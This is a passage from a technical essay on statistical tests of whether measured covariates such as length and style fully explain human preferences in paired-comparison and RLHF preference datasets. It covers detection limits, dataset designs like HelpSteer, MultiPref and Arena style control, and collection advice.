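4. In the test set, check whether the predicted residuals f agree with the actual residuals r.

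If p is the probability that the covariates give to the first response, the statistic is

Z = Σ f·r / √(Σ f² p(1 − p))

and a 5% test rejects when Z exceeds 1.64. Suppose the flexible model has learned that people prefer warmer responses, so that f is 1 when the first response is warmer and −1 when the second is. In 10,000 test comparisons, the covariates predict 50% every time, but the warmer response wins 53%. The numerator is 300, the denominator is 50, and Z is 6. The texts therefore predict something that the covariates miss, even though no response appears twice.

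The fitted weights are never exactly right, so some of the covariates' effect remains in the residuals, and f may predict it. The test must correct for this. Janková and colleagues do so by removing from f the part that the covariates can predict. In the simplest case, the analyst regresses f on the differences in covariates, weighting each comparison by p(1 − p), and uses the remainder in place of f. Small errors in the weights then have almost no effect on Z.

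### What residual prediction can find

The test finds unmeasured features that recur. If many responses contain limericks and people like them, the flexible model can learn this from the training prompts and use it on the test prompts. If only one response contains a limerick, the model can't learn its effect from other responses. That response could have the largest intrinsic score in the dataset and still contribute almost nothing to Z. The maximum test could detect it only if enough people had compared it with other responses.

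An analyst with many comparisons per response could split the comparisons, rather than the prompts, at random. The same response would then appear in both sets, and a flexible model could memorise that a particular text tends to win. The test would detect quirks of individual responses as well as shared features. But a rejection would no longer show that the missing feature recurs, so running the test both ways would be worthwhile.

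The result also depends on what the flexible model can learn. If annotators reward factual accuracy and the model can't recognise errors, f will be mostly noise and the test will rarely reject. A failure to reject therefore shows only that this model, with this much training data, found nothing that helped on new prompts. The analyst can try several models on the training set and run the test with the best one without raising the false rejection rate, as long as the test set isn't used to choose it.

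The flexible model may also learn a nonlinear effect of a measured covariate, such as a preference for medium-length responses, rather than the effect of a missing one. Janková and colleagues present this as an advantage, because an analyst can aim the test at nonlinear effects and interactions. An analyst who wants to test only whether the list of covariates is complete should first fit a flexible function of the covariates, then check whether the text still predicts the residuals.

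This kind of test is easier to interpret than one that only rejects, because the analyst can read the comparisons where f is largest. If nearly all the preferred responses in those comparisons open by acknowledging the user's problem, that suggests a new covariate. The analyst can measure it, add it to the model and repeat the test on fresh data.

### What happens when a covariate is missing

Leaving a covariate out of a model that has both free scores and covariates can distort the scores, as *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* shows by simulation. Its covariates, like home advantage or screen position, describe comparisons rather than subjects. Every pair among about 100 subjects was compared once, with two covariates that each equalled 1 or −1 and had a weight of 0.3. The paper fitted the correct model, a model missing one covariate and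 a model with no covariates, and repeated this 10,000 times.

With both covariates in the model, the errors in the estimated scores followed the expected normal curve. With one missing, the estimates were biased for subjects whose true scores were not zero, and with both missing, the bias was larger. In the simulation behind the published plots, both covariates tended to favour the subject at the same end of the list, one in 70% of comparisons and the other in 80%. The freely estimated scores probably absorbed this advantage. In another of the paper's simulations, where the covariate always favoured the subject earlier in the list, adding more subjects did not remove the error.

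Screen position could cause the same problem. If an interface usually shows a particular response first and people tend to pick whichever response comes first, a model that omits position will give that response too high a free score. A pooled test could then reject because of the interface, even if the covariates fully explain what people think of the texts.

The paper also proposes comparing models A and B by the share of comparisons in which A gave the actual outcome a higher probability. A value above 50% is supposed to favour A. In the simulations, the correct model scored 58% to 61% against the model missing one covariate and 59% to 60% against the model missing both. The measure therefore doesn't track how many covariates are missing. In one setting, it was 61.3% with one missing and 59.5% with both missing.

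For the 2018–19 National Basketball Association season, the measure was 59% in favour of a model with home advantage over one without it. Including home advantage raises the home team's predicted chance of winning in nearly every game, so the measure is roughly the share of games that home teams won. The model's estimate of home advantage, 0.45 with a standard error of 0.065, is much better evidence. On the 82 postseason games, the fitted models gave a measure of 56%, or about 46 games. Even if 50% were the right benchmark, chance would produce at least 46 about 16% of the time.

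50% is generally the wrong benchmark, because the measure ignores how far apart the two predictions are. Suppose the favourite has a 70% chance of winning every comparison. Model B predicts exactly that, and model A predicts 90%. Model A gives the actual outcome a higher probability whenever the favourite wins, so it scores 70% against model B. Log loss ranks the models correctly, with 0.61 for model B and 0.76 for model A.

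## How large an unmodelled driver must be to be detected

Before collecting judgments, an analyst would want to know how strongly people must like or dislike something unmeasured for a test to detect it. Fan and colleagues have no theorem about the power of their maximum test, but its standard error and threshold give a rough answer. The detection limits and worked examples below are approximate calculations of this kind, not published results, except where a named paper proves them. Most of these calculations assume that the ratios for different responses are independent and roughly normal.

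### The smallest score the maximum test can find

Suppose a response appears in m comparisons and, based on the covariates, has about an even chance of winning each one. Each comparison then contributes ½ × ½ = ¼ to the information about the response's intrinsic score, so the standard error of that score is 1/√(m/4), or 2/√m.

For independent ratios and a 5% test, the threshold c is 3.66 for 200 responses, 4.56 for 10,000 and 5.45 for a million. It grows with the number of responses, n, roughly like √(2 log n), which gives 3.26, 4.29 and 5.26.

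If a response's true intrinsic score is c standard errors from zero, its estimate is about as likely to pass the threshold as to fall short. The score that the test finds half the time is therefore

α ≈ 2c/√m, or roughly 2√(2 log n)/√m

To find it 80% of the time, the score has to be larger by another 0.84 standard errors.

*Global and Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Logistic Regression Models* (Ma, Cai and Li, 2018) proves related results for a test that also uses the largest of many corrected and standardised coefficients. If M is that maximum and all p coefficients are zero, M² − 2 log p + log log p approaches a fixed distribution as the data grow. This gives thresholds for M of 3.70 with 200 coefficients and 4.58 with 10,000, close to the figures above. The paper also proves that when few enough coefficients are nonzero, no test can reliably detect a largest coefficient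 much smaller than √(log p / N), where N is the number of observations. In that case, the maximum test is as good as any, up to a constant factor. The theorems don't apply directly to intrinsic scores, because they assume that every covariate varies substantially across the observations, whereas any one response is absent from nearly every comparison.

In the simulation by Fan and colleagues, each item had about 15,900 comparisons, which gave a standard error of about 0.016. With that standard error, the test would detect a single intrinsic score of about 0.06 half the time. A score of that size raises the chance of winning an otherwise even comparison from 50% to only about 51.5%.

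With fewer comparisons, the limit rises quickly. The table gives the win rate at which the test detects a single exceptional response about half the time, if the covariates predict an even split in all of that response's comparisons.

| Comparisons per response | Among 200 responses | Among 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 56% | 57% |
| 10,000 | 51.8% | 52.3% |

The smallest detectable score depends much less on the number of responses than on the number of comparisons per response. Going from 200 responses to 10,000 raises it by only a quarter, while quadrupling the comparisons per response halves it. Detecting a response that wins 60% of the time takes about 335 comparisons per response among 200 responses, and about 520 among 10,000. Since each comparison involves two responses, the totals are 33,500 and 2.6 million comparisons.

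The analyst needs most of those comparisons because they don't know which response to test. An analyst who named the suspect response in advance could use the ordinary threshold of 1.96 and would need only about 100 comparisons of that response.

A comparison carries less information when the covariates strongly favour one side. If they predict a 90% chance for one side, the comparison contributes 0.09 to the information, instead of the 0.25 from an even comparison, so reaching the same standard error requires 2.8 times as many such comparisons.

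### Too few comparisons to reject at all

The normal approximation is inaccurate when each response has only a few comparisons, but an exact calculation is easy. Suppose that, under the full-explanation hypothesis, each response has a 50% chance of winning any comparison. The analyst tests each response's win count separately, with a Bonferroni correction that divides the 5% significance level by the number of responses.

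The probability that a response wins all or loses all of its m comparisons by chance is 2 × (½)^m. With 200 responses, the correction requires a probability of at most 0.025%, which takes at least 13 comparisons per response. With 10,000 responses, it requires at most 0.0005%, which takes at least 19. With fewer comparisons per response, the test cannot reject even if a response wins or loses all of them.

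With 13 comparisons, the test can reject only if a response wins all of them, and a response with a true win rate of 90% does so only 25% of the time. With 28 comparisons, the test can reject with up to four losses, and the chance of detecting the same response rises to 86%.

### A few large departures or many small ones

The maximum test works best when only a few ratios have nonzero means, and pooled tests work best when many do. Suppose there are 100 independent ratios, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of either 1 or −1. The maximum test, with a Bonferroni threshold of 3.48, rejects only about 48% of the time. A pooled test that adds up the squared ratios rejects almost always, because the sum averages 200 and the 5% threshold is 124.

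If instead one ratio has a mean of 5 and the other 99 have a mean of zero, the maximum test is more powerful. It rejects about 94% of the time, while the pooled test rejects about 50% of the time because chance variation in the other 99 squares can obscure the large one. With 100 near-even comparisons per response, a mean ratio of 1 corresponds to a 55% win rate and a mean ratio of 5 to about 75%.

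An analyst who doesn't know which situation to expect can run both tests at a size of 2.5% each, which keeps the combined size at or below 5%. The power is still about 91% against the single large departure and almost 100% against the many small ones, so the analyst loses very little power by running both.

The gap between the tests widens as the number of responses grows. The next table assumes 10,000 responses, of which some have intrinsic scores of equal size and the rest have none. It shows how many standard errors from zero those scores must be for each test to detect the departure about half the time.

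| Non-zero intrinsic scores | Maximum test | Pooled test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

The maximum test also gets easier to pass as more scores are non-zero, since luck only has to push one of them over the threshold. But the pooled test improves much faster. If all 10,000 responses have non-zero scores and 100 comparisons each, the pooled test needs intrinsic scores only 0.15 standard errors from zero. That is a score of 0.03 in either direction, which gives win rates of 50.8% and 49.2%. The dataset as a whole would show that something was missing, but no analyst could identify a single exceptional response from it.

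The pooled column is probably more relevant for preference data, because leaving out a quality such as warmth usually produces a dense departure. This assumes that responses have enough comparisons for a pooled test to work.

### Limits that apply to every test

A different test might conceivably do much better than either of these. *Hypothesis testing for high-dimensional sparse binary regression* (Mukherjee, Pillai and Lin, 2013) proves limits on what any test can do in a setting close to a preference dataset. The data are p independent counts, each out of r trials, and the null hypothesis is that every count comes from a fair coin. Separate pairs of responses, each judged by r people, fit this setting if the covariates predict an even split for every pair.

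With one judgment per pair, no test can detect an unmodelled driver, however strong the preferences are and however many pairs have them. If people always prefer one response in each pair, but nothing indicates which one, the labels are indistinguishable from coin tosses. Tests that predict the residuals avoid this problem only by assuming that the texts indicate the preferred response through features that recur across pairs.

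A second judgment per pair makes it possible to detect dense departures. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, with p pairs and r judgments of each, a sum-of-squares test detects k such departures if each true share differs from 50% by a large enough multiple of √(√p / (kr)), and that no test can detect them if the shares are much closer to 50% than that. With two judgments per pair, the sum of squares counts the pairs whose annotators agreed. Among 10,000 pairs, chance agreement is 50%, with a standard error of half a percentage point. If the true share is 56.4% in every pair, in one direction or the other, agreement rises to 50.8%, and a 5% test detects this about half the time.

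Departures from a fair coin are harder to detect when they occur in only a few pairs, and detecting them takes more judgments per pair. If fewer than about √p of the counts depart and r is much smaller than log p, every test fails, even if people are unanimous on those pairs. If five people judge each of 10,000 pairs by tossing coins, they will be unanimous on about 625 pairs, give or take 24. Another 20 pairs with genuinely unanimous preferences would be too few to distinguish from this chance variation.

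Once r is much larger than log p, sparse departures become detectable, and the theorem gives the detection threshold with its exact constant. For a single departure in the logistic model, the threshold is √(8 log p / r). This matches the rough limit for the maximum test, 2√(2 log n)/√m, with p counts of r trials each in place of n responses with m comparisons each. So in large samples, no test can improve on the maximum test when there are up to about p^(1/4) departures, or ten in 10,000.

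When there are between p^(1/4) and √p departures, or roughly ten to 100 among 10,000 ratios, a method called higher criticism can detect smaller departures than the maximum test can, though only by a constant factor. It counts how many ratios exceed each of a series of thresholds and compares each count with the number expected by chance. Among 10,000 ratios, about 27 would exceed 3 in absolute value by chance. Finding 60 would be strong evidence of a departure, even if none reached 4.56. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) shows that the method succeeds wherever the likelihood-ratio test does, without requiring the analyst to know the number or size of the departures.

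The same division appears in linear regression. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, find that the classical pooled test is close to optimal for dense departures and that testing coefficients one by one is optimal for very sparse ones. Both fall short between these extremes, where higher criticism still works. Ingster, Tsybakov and Verzelen (2010), in *Detection boundary in sparse regression*, show that, under some conditions, the detection limit for sparse departures still holds when there are many more coefficients than observations.

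These theorems assume independent counts, but win counts in a connected comparison graph are dependent. In *Detection Thresholds for the β-Model on Sparse Graphs*, Mukherjee, Mukherjee and Sen (2016) test for a few unusually popular members in a network model with the same kind of dependence, where every link adds to the counts of two members. Higher criticism and the maximum test perform relative to each other as they do for independent counts, and every test fails if members have far fewer than log n links on average. This failure is partly due to their model, in which popularity can at most double the chance of a link.

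The network model provides only indirect evidence about comparison data. In that model, the chance of a link depends on the sum of two members' popularities, whereas the outcome of a comparison depends on the difference between two scores. Popular members also raise the total number of links, which is the best signal when there are many such members. Comparison data has no equivalent signal, because the total number of wins always equals the number of comparisons.

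Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, prove a detection limit for paired comparisons, but for a different hypothesis, namely that some set of scores can reproduce the choice probabilities. With n items and k comparisons of every pair, the smallest typical deviation that a test can detect is on the order of 1/√(nk). For 200 items and ten comparisons per pair, that is about two percentage points, multiplied by a constant that the theorem does not specify.

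Their statistic uses only pairs that people compared more than once. It can detect preference cycles, for example, but not a missing covariate that only raises some responses' scores. Comparisons between responses with non-zero intrinsic scores still follow a Bradley–Terry model, so the test can't detect those scores, even when the covariates explain very little.

### What more comparisons cannot reveal

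These limits apply to the intrinsic scores, which exclude whatever part of an unmeasured driver the covariates predict. If the covariates' correlation with the driver is R, detecting the rest takes 1/(1 − R²) times as many comparisons per response as it would with no correlation. This factor is 2.8 when R is 0.8, about 10 when R is 0.95 and about 50 when R is 0.99, and no number of comparisons is enough when R is 1.

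A rejection can also mislead an analyst about how much an unmeasured driver matters. Suppose people care a great deal about warmth, and length predicts 98% of the variance in warmth. With enough data, the test will reject, but the intrinsic scores will be small, and the analyst could wrongly conclude that people care about little except length. More comparisons would not fix this, because the weight on length would still include the part of warmth's effect that length predicts. To separate the effects of warmth and length, the analyst needs to measure warmth or collect responses in which the two vary independently.

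### When a large sample rejects for a trivial reason

With enough comparisons, the test will reject the full-explanation hypothesis even if the intrinsic scores are too small to matter. If each of 200 responses had a million comparisons, the maximum test would detect a single intrinsic score of 0.007 half the time, although a response with that score would win only 50.2% of its otherwise even comparisons. The test would correctly reject the hypothesis, but few people would say the covariates had failed to explain preferences.

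Whether an effect is negligible also depends on whether the goal is to explain choices or to train a model. A score of 0.06 changes a win probability by 1.5 percentage points, which hardly matters when describing what people like. But in the earlier training example with β = 0.02, a reward difference of 0.06 multiplies a response's odds by e³, or about 20, at the optimum.

A p-value depends on both the size of the effect and the amount of data, so an analyst should also report an interval for the size of the effect. For a response chosen in advance, an approximate 95% interval is the corrected score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, based on the normal approximation that Fan and colleagues prove for corrected scores. This interval is too narrow for the response with the largest ratio, because luck probably helped make that ratio the largest. Replacing 1.96 with the threshold c gives intervals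 that cover all the responses' scores at once.

For example, suppose the most extreme response in a dataset as large as the published simulation has a corrected score of 0.07. The ratio is 4.4, so the test rejects. The interval runs from 0.01 to 0.13, which corresponds to a win rate between 50.3% and 53.2% in even comparisons, so the response is only slightly exceptional.

Suppose that 200 responses have 100 comparisons each, and one of them has a corrected score of 0.3. The ratio is only 1.5, so this response gives no reason to reject. But its interval runs from −0.43 to 1.03, which corresponds to win rates from 39% to 74%. The preference could therefore be much stronger than the one in the large dataset, even though only the large dataset led to a rejection.

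For a pooled test, the natural quantity to report is σ, the standard deviation of the intrinsic scores. An analyst can estimate it from how far the average squared ratio exceeds 1, the value expected from chance alone. Suppose 10,000 responses have 100 near-even comparisons each, and the average squared ratio is 1.05. The excess is about 3.5 standard errors, so the p-value is about 0.0002. But the estimate of σ is only 0.045, with an interval from about 0.03 to 0.06. Two responses with identical covariates would typically differ by about 0.06 in score, which gives the higher-scoring one a 51.6% chance of being preferred.

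An interval for σ can also support the claim that the covariates explain nearly everything, which a failure to reject cannot do by itself. The analyst first decides how large σ could be without mattering, say 0.1. In the example with 10,000 responses, the whole interval lies below 0.1, so the data support the claim for practical purposes, even though the p-value is tiny. If 500 responses had only ten comparisons each and the average squared ratio was exactly 1, the test would detect no misfit. But σ could still be as high as about 0.22, so the data would neither support the claim nor rule it out.

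## Whether human preference datasets permit these tests

A dataset needs repeated labels on the same pair, or responses that appear in several pairs, to reveal the intrinsic scores of individual responses. Most preference data offer neither. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a method for learning preference strength, notes that large-scale RLHF typically uses each comparison only once.

### Six dataset designs

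Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, which Bai, Jones and colleagues released in 2022, set the usual pattern. A crowdworker chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn and picked the better one. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor similarly types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) uses a release of about 55,000 such votes.

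Newer datasets collect more judgments per prompt. MultiPref has four labels for each of 10,461 pairs, spread over 5,323 prompts. In Community Alignment, which Meta released in 2025, people choose the best of four responses, and more than 2,500 of the prompts have at least ten annotators.

| Dataset | Responses per prompt | Labels per pair | Pairs per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpful-and-harmless | 2 | 1 | 1 |
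| Arena votes | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| PRISM, opening prompts | up to 4 | 1 person rates all | up to 3, derived from ratings |
| MultiPref | about 2 pairs per prompt | 4 | at most about 2 on average |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2 | 3–5 collected, 3 kept | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 4 | 1 choice among four, or 10 and more on some prompts | 3, derived from choices |

PRISM is less useful than its row suggests, because its six comparisons per prompt all come from one person's four ratings. Suppose the four responses have identical covariates. If six independent coin tosses decided the comparisons, some response would win all three of its comparisons half the time. When ratings decide them, the top-rated response always wins all three unless it ties for first place. A test that treated the comparisons as independent would therefore find intrinsic scores even if the person had rated at random.

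A choice among four responses counts as one observation, not as three pairwise comparisons. The natural model is Luce's extension of Bradley–Terry, in which response i, with score s_i, wins with probability e^(s_i) divided by the sum of e^(s_j) over all four responses. If ten people choose among four responses with identical covariates and split 6–2–1–1, a test of equal win probabilities gives a p-value of roughly 8%. One such prompt is weak evidence, but pooling 2,500 of them would give a powerful test, provided that the people judging each prompt saw the same four responses.

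### Labels that the publisher removed

Repeated labels are useful only if the publisher releases them individually and unfiltered. A majority vote records 4–0 and 3–1 votes as the same result. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, released the individual annotations for MultiPref and for HelpSteer2, an earlier Nvidia dataset with three to five annotators per pair. The original HelpSteer2 release left out pairs with high disagreement, which reduced it from about 12,000 pairs to about 10,000.

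Filtering can make random labels appear to agree. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues kept the three labels that agreed most. Suppose five annotators each toss a coin to choose between "slightly better" and "slightly worse". At least three will choose the same label, so the three kept labels always agree. With four annotators, any two of the kept labels agree 75% of the time, compared with 50% before filtering.

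Weighted Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is 0.89 for the filtered HelpSteer3-Preference. Without filtering, Zhang and colleagues calculate 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The annotators and tasks also differed, so filtering may not explain the whole gap. Still, an agreement test on the filtered labels could easily reject a true hypothesis.

### Why one label per pair is not enough

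Suppose each response has an intrinsic score that is unrelated to its covariates, and each response appears in one pair with one label. For a pair with covariates x_i and x_j, the analyst sees a win for i with probability

g(x_i, x_j) = E[σ(β·(x_i − x_j) + α_i − α_j)]

where E averages over the possible intrinsic scores. Now imagine a second world with no intrinsic scores, in which the probability of a win is exactly g(x_i, x_j). Labels on different pairs are independent in both worlds, because no response appears twice. The covariates and labels therefore have the same joint distribution in both worlds, and no test that uses only those data can tell them apart, however many pairs there are.

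As with the normally distributed intrinsic scores discussed earlier, g is usually flatter than the original curve. Suppose the difference between the two intrinsic scores is 1 or −1, with equal probability:

| Score difference from covariates | Win rate without intrinsic scores | Win rate with them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 69% |
| 2 | 88% | 84% |

The flatter curve is not exactly logistic, so a test on a very large dataset might reject the linear-score claim. But the test would give the same result in the second world, even though the covariates there explain everything.

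The argument covers only the measured covariates and the labels, so it does not rule out the residual-prediction tests, which also use the texts.

### What a second label adds

In the first row of the table, the covariates predict an even split, but the true score differences are ±1. In each pair, then, one response has a 73.1% chance of winning and the other 26.9%. Two independent annotators agree if both pick the first response or both pick the second:

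0.731² + 0.269² = 0.607

The annotators agree 60.7% of the time, while the hypothesis that measured covariates fully explain preferences predicts 50%. If annotators judged 170 pairs twice, they would agree on about 103, compared with 85 under the hypothesis. A two-sided 5% test would detect this difference with 80% power. Intrinsic scores can only raise agreement above 50% here, so an analyst could justify a one-sided test, which needs about 135 pairs for the same power.

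The same idea works when the covariates favour one side. Let p be the predicted probability that the first response wins, q the true one, and y₁ and y₂ the two labels, each 1 or 0. Then the expected value of the product of the two residuals is

E[(y₁ − p)(y₂ − p)] = (q − p)²

This is zero if the prediction is right and positive if it is too high or too low. The pooled test averages the product over all pairs. In the second row of the table, where the covariates predict 69%, the expected agreement is 57.3% under the hypothesis and 64.5% with the intrinsic scores. As with residual prediction, the analyst should estimate p with a flexible function of the covariates.

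Agreement above 50% is therefore not enough to reject the hypothesis that the measured covariates fully explain preferences, since covariates alone can produce it. MultiPref's κ of 0.27 shows that its annotators share some preferences, but length and formatting could account for them. MultiPref does permit the pooled test. Each response pair has four labels, which gives six pairs of annotators to compare. If the covariates predicted an even split on every response pair, the standard error of the agreement rate would be only 0.2 percentage points.

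Asking one person how strongly they prefer a response is cheaper than asking a second person, but it was a poor substitute in the MultiPref experiments of *ResponseRank*. Using agreement among the four annotators to measure preference strength raised a reward model's accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points. Using the annotators' own ratings of their preferences as slight or clear raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

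### From a pair to a response

If 73% of people prefer A to B and the covariates predict 50%, repeated labels show that something about this pair is missing from the covariates. They do not show whether people like A, dislike B, or react to something that appears only when the two are side by side, such as an error in B that A happens to correct. A third response, C, with the same covariates can help:

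| Explanation | A over B | A over C | B over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People especially like A | 73% | 73% | 50% |
| People especially dislike B | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| The effect is specific to the pair | 73% | 50% | 50% |

No scores can produce the last row, because if A and B both tie with C, they should also tie with each other. The first row could mean either that people like A or that they dislike B and C equally. If A also beats D, E and F more often than the covariates predict, A is much more likely to be the exceptional one. A dataset with two responses per prompt cannot provide this evidence, even with a thousand labels per pair.

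### What separate prompts do to the maximum test

Fan and colleagues assume that every possible pair enters the comparison graph with the same probability. In a preference dataset, that probability is zero for any two responses to different prompts. HelpSteer3-Preference has 80,952 responses and therefore about 3.3 billion possible pairs, of which people compared 40,476.

Each response has one opponent, so np, the expected number of opponents in the theory, is 1. The theorem requires np to be at least a constant times κ²(k + d). With 12 covariates, this condition fails unless the constant is below 1/12, even if all responses are equally good and none has an intrinsic score. The normal-approximation term in the bound on the test's size is about 21 times an unspecified constant, compared with 2.5 times that constant in the published simulation.

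Keeping only the largest connected part of the graph, as Fan and colleagues did for the Pokémon data, would leave two responses from HelpSteer3-Preference and at most four from PRISM's opening prompts. Four responses are too few even to estimate the weights of 12 covariates.

Estimating the weights does not require a connected graph, because all prompts share them. Pukdee and colleagues define a measure of connectivity that depends on both the model and the data. For free scores, it is equivalent to the Fiedler value of the comparison graph, which is zero whenever the graph is disconnected. For linear scores, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix of the features, which can be positive even if every pair has its own prompt. They estimated it for linear models on embeddings, relative to a common test set, and obtained 0.00033 for Anthropic's data and 0.0015 for a dataset of online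 forum posts. A dataset with a disconnected comparison graph can therefore be adequate for fitting a reward model even though it cannot be used to compare intrinsic scores across prompts.

An analyst could still adapt the maximum test. When pairs share no responses, one response's excess wins are the other's missing wins, so their ratios are equal in size and the maximum is taken over pairs. With enough labels per pair, the analyst could replace the normal approximation with exact binomial p-values. MultiPref's four labels per pair are too few, because about 1,300 of its 10,461 pairs would be unanimous even if annotators chose at random with equal probability, so unanimity alone could not single out any pair.

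### Language models as the items

Another option is to give each language model, rather than each response, a free score. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, count more than two million votes on over 150 models in Arena's first year. Their method assumes a connected comparison graph, which is reasonable at this scale.

This changes the hypothesis, because a model's strength is the average appeal of its responses beyond what the covariates explain, and quirks of single responses average out. Suppose half of a model's responses have an intrinsic score of 1 and half have −1. The model's strength can then be about average, and a test on model strengths would find nothing, even though people have strong unexplained preferences about every response. Repeated comparisons of two models also don't count as repeated labels. *Fisher Random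 Walk* (Zhang, Belloni and colleagues, 2025) compares each pair of models L times, but with a separately drawn random prompt each time.

The covariates can also describe the prompt. Avelar Menendez and colleagues give model i the score β_0i + β_i·x, where x might be prompt length, and call β_0i the intrinsic performance that the prompt does not explain. They find that the ranking of five models changes with prompt length, and that for long prompts the data no longer support a clear order. But β_0i is the model's strength at x = 0, so it would change if length were measured from its average instead of from zero. That means it is not an intrinsic score in the sense of the full-explanation hypothesis. Testing whether features of the responses explain why one model beats another requires covariates that describe the responses.

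### Arena's style control

Arena's style control does this. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced it in *Does Style Matter?* (2024). If models a and b wrote responses A and B, then

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_a − θ_b + γ·z)

Here θ_a and θ_b are the strengths of the two models, z contains the differences between the responses in four style features, and γ contains the weights of those differences. The features are length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature, the method divides the difference between the two responses' values by the sum of those values, then standardises the result across all votes. Responses of 300 and 100 tokens give (300 − 100)/400 = 0.5 before standardising, and so do responses of 1,200 and 400 tokens.

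One logistic regression estimates the model strengths, θ, and the style weights together. This is possible because a model's responses vary in style from prompt to prompt, while its strength stays the same. The strengths replace the intrinsic scores, so the full-explanation hypothesis becomes that all the θs are equal.

In the 2024 results, the regression weight was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are equally strong and their responses differ only in length, by one standard deviation on the standardised scale, the longer response wins 56% of the time. For an equivalent difference in lists, the response with more lists wins 50.8% of the time. When the regression left out length, the weight on lists rose to 0.111, presumably because longer answers contain more lists and the list weight picked up some of length's effect.

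With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose in the ranking. The models still differed in score. If the four style features explained all the differences between them, only chance differences would have remained. Those models are now old, and newer votes may give the features different weights.

The differences that remain after style control may not measure substance alone. Suppose model a beats model b 60% of the time and its responses are typically one standard deviation longer. The log odds are 0.405, of which length accounts for 0.249, so a's adjusted win rate is about 54%. If longer answers are also more complete, some of that 0.249 reflects completeness, and the correction removes too much. Li and colleagues acknowledge that length may correlate with content quality.

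Ties cause a further problem because the Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow them, and Arena voters often declare them. A common solution is to count a tie as half a win for each side. If 30% of votes are ties and the rest split evenly, the variance of an outcome is 0.175 rather than the model's 0.25, so a test based on the model's variance would reject too rarely. Ameli and colleagues tried two classical models with one extra parameter for ties, and both were off by more than 10% on tied outcomes. Letting the tendency to tie vary between pairs of language models reduced the error about a hundredfold.

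### A collection design that would permit a test

A team that can collect 40,000 judgments, slightly fewer than the 41,844 in MultiPref, could choose 500 prompts, generate five responses to each, and have eight people judge each of the ten pairs per prompt. Each response would then be compared with four others and appear in 32 judgments.

Five responses is a compromise. *HelpSteer* (2023), which describes the first dataset in Nvidia's series, notes that comparison work grows quadratically with the number of responses per prompt. Ten responses would need 45 pairs. Rating each response separately takes less work, but the resulting comparisons would not be independent, as in PRISM.

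The collection would work as follows:

1. Fix the list of covariates before anyone sees the labels, and include some pairs that match closely on all of them.
2. Randomise which response appears first, and record it.
3. Give each annotator at most one pair per prompt. With 200 annotators, each would judge 200 pairs, compared with an average of 225 in MultiPref.
4. Keep and publish every label, including ties, with an anonymous identifier for the annotator, which also helps in checking whether different kinds of annotator disagree.
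5. Set the thresholds by simulating labels from the fitted covariate model on the same pairs, because the theorem for the maximum test does not cover separate prompts.

If the covariates predict roughly even splits, a pooled test on these data would have about 80% power when the standard deviation of the intrinsic scores is 0.09. At that standard deviation, two responses with identical covariates would typically split people 53 to 47. The design also allows a check for effects specific to a pair, because each prompt has ten win rates and only four free scores, which leaves six degrees of freedom.

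Identifying individual responses that deviate from their predictions is harder. In a Bonferroni-corrected 5% test across 2,500 responses, a response predicted to have an even chance in each of its 32 judgments would have to win at least 28 or at most four to be flagged. A response with a true win rate of 86% would be flagged only about half the time.

A small second round of judgments would help much more than enlarging the first. The team could pick the 20 most extreme responses, generate ten new opponents for each, and collect ten fresh judgments per new pair, which adds 2,000 judgments, or 5% of the original budget. Because the 20 responses are chosen without using the new labels, the correction only has to cover 20 tests. If the covariates predict that a response will win 50 of its 100 new judgments, 66 wins would be a significant departure.

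## Other reasons a test can reject

A response that wins 66 of 100 judgments when the covariates predict 50 doesn't fit the model, but the cause may be something other than an unmeasured quality that people like. The analyst may have used the wrong formula for a covariate already on the list, pooled people with different tastes, or shown that response first every time. Each of these can be mistaken for an intrinsic score, and each needs its own check. The numerical examples below are invented unless a named paper reports them.

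### The wrong function of the covariates

Suppose each extra 100 words adds 0.4 to a response's score when the prompt asks for an explanation and subtracts 0.4 when it asks for a quick fact. If the prompts are split evenly between the two kinds and the model's only covariate is length, the fitted weight on length is about zero, and the model predicts an even split for every pair. But on an explanation prompt, a response 200 words longer than its rival wins 69% of the time, so it seems to have unmeasured appeal. Two annotators would agree on such a pair 57% of the time, but the model predicts 50%. A test based on repeated labels would therefore reject, even though preferences depend only on length and the kind of prompt.

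To rule this out, the analyst should let the covariates have more flexible effects before adding any intrinsic scores. A good start is to add the two terms suggested earlier, squared length and an interaction between length and the kind of prompt. Squared length enters the regression as L_i² − L_j², where L is length. It is easy to use (L_i − L_j)² by mistake, but that has the same value whichever response comes first, so it cannot favour either one. An ordinary test of whether the weights on the added terms are zero works even when each response appears only once.

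An analyst who doesn't know which terms to add can fit a flexible function f of the covariates and the kind of prompt, and use f for response i minus f for response j as the score difference. But if f is too flexible, the test can fail to reject when it should. Few responses have exactly the same covariates, so f can memorise which combinations won and absorb the intrinsic scores. Choosing the amount of flexibility that gives the lowest log loss on new prompts avoids most of this, because memorised results don't improve predictions on those prompts.

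### The wrong link

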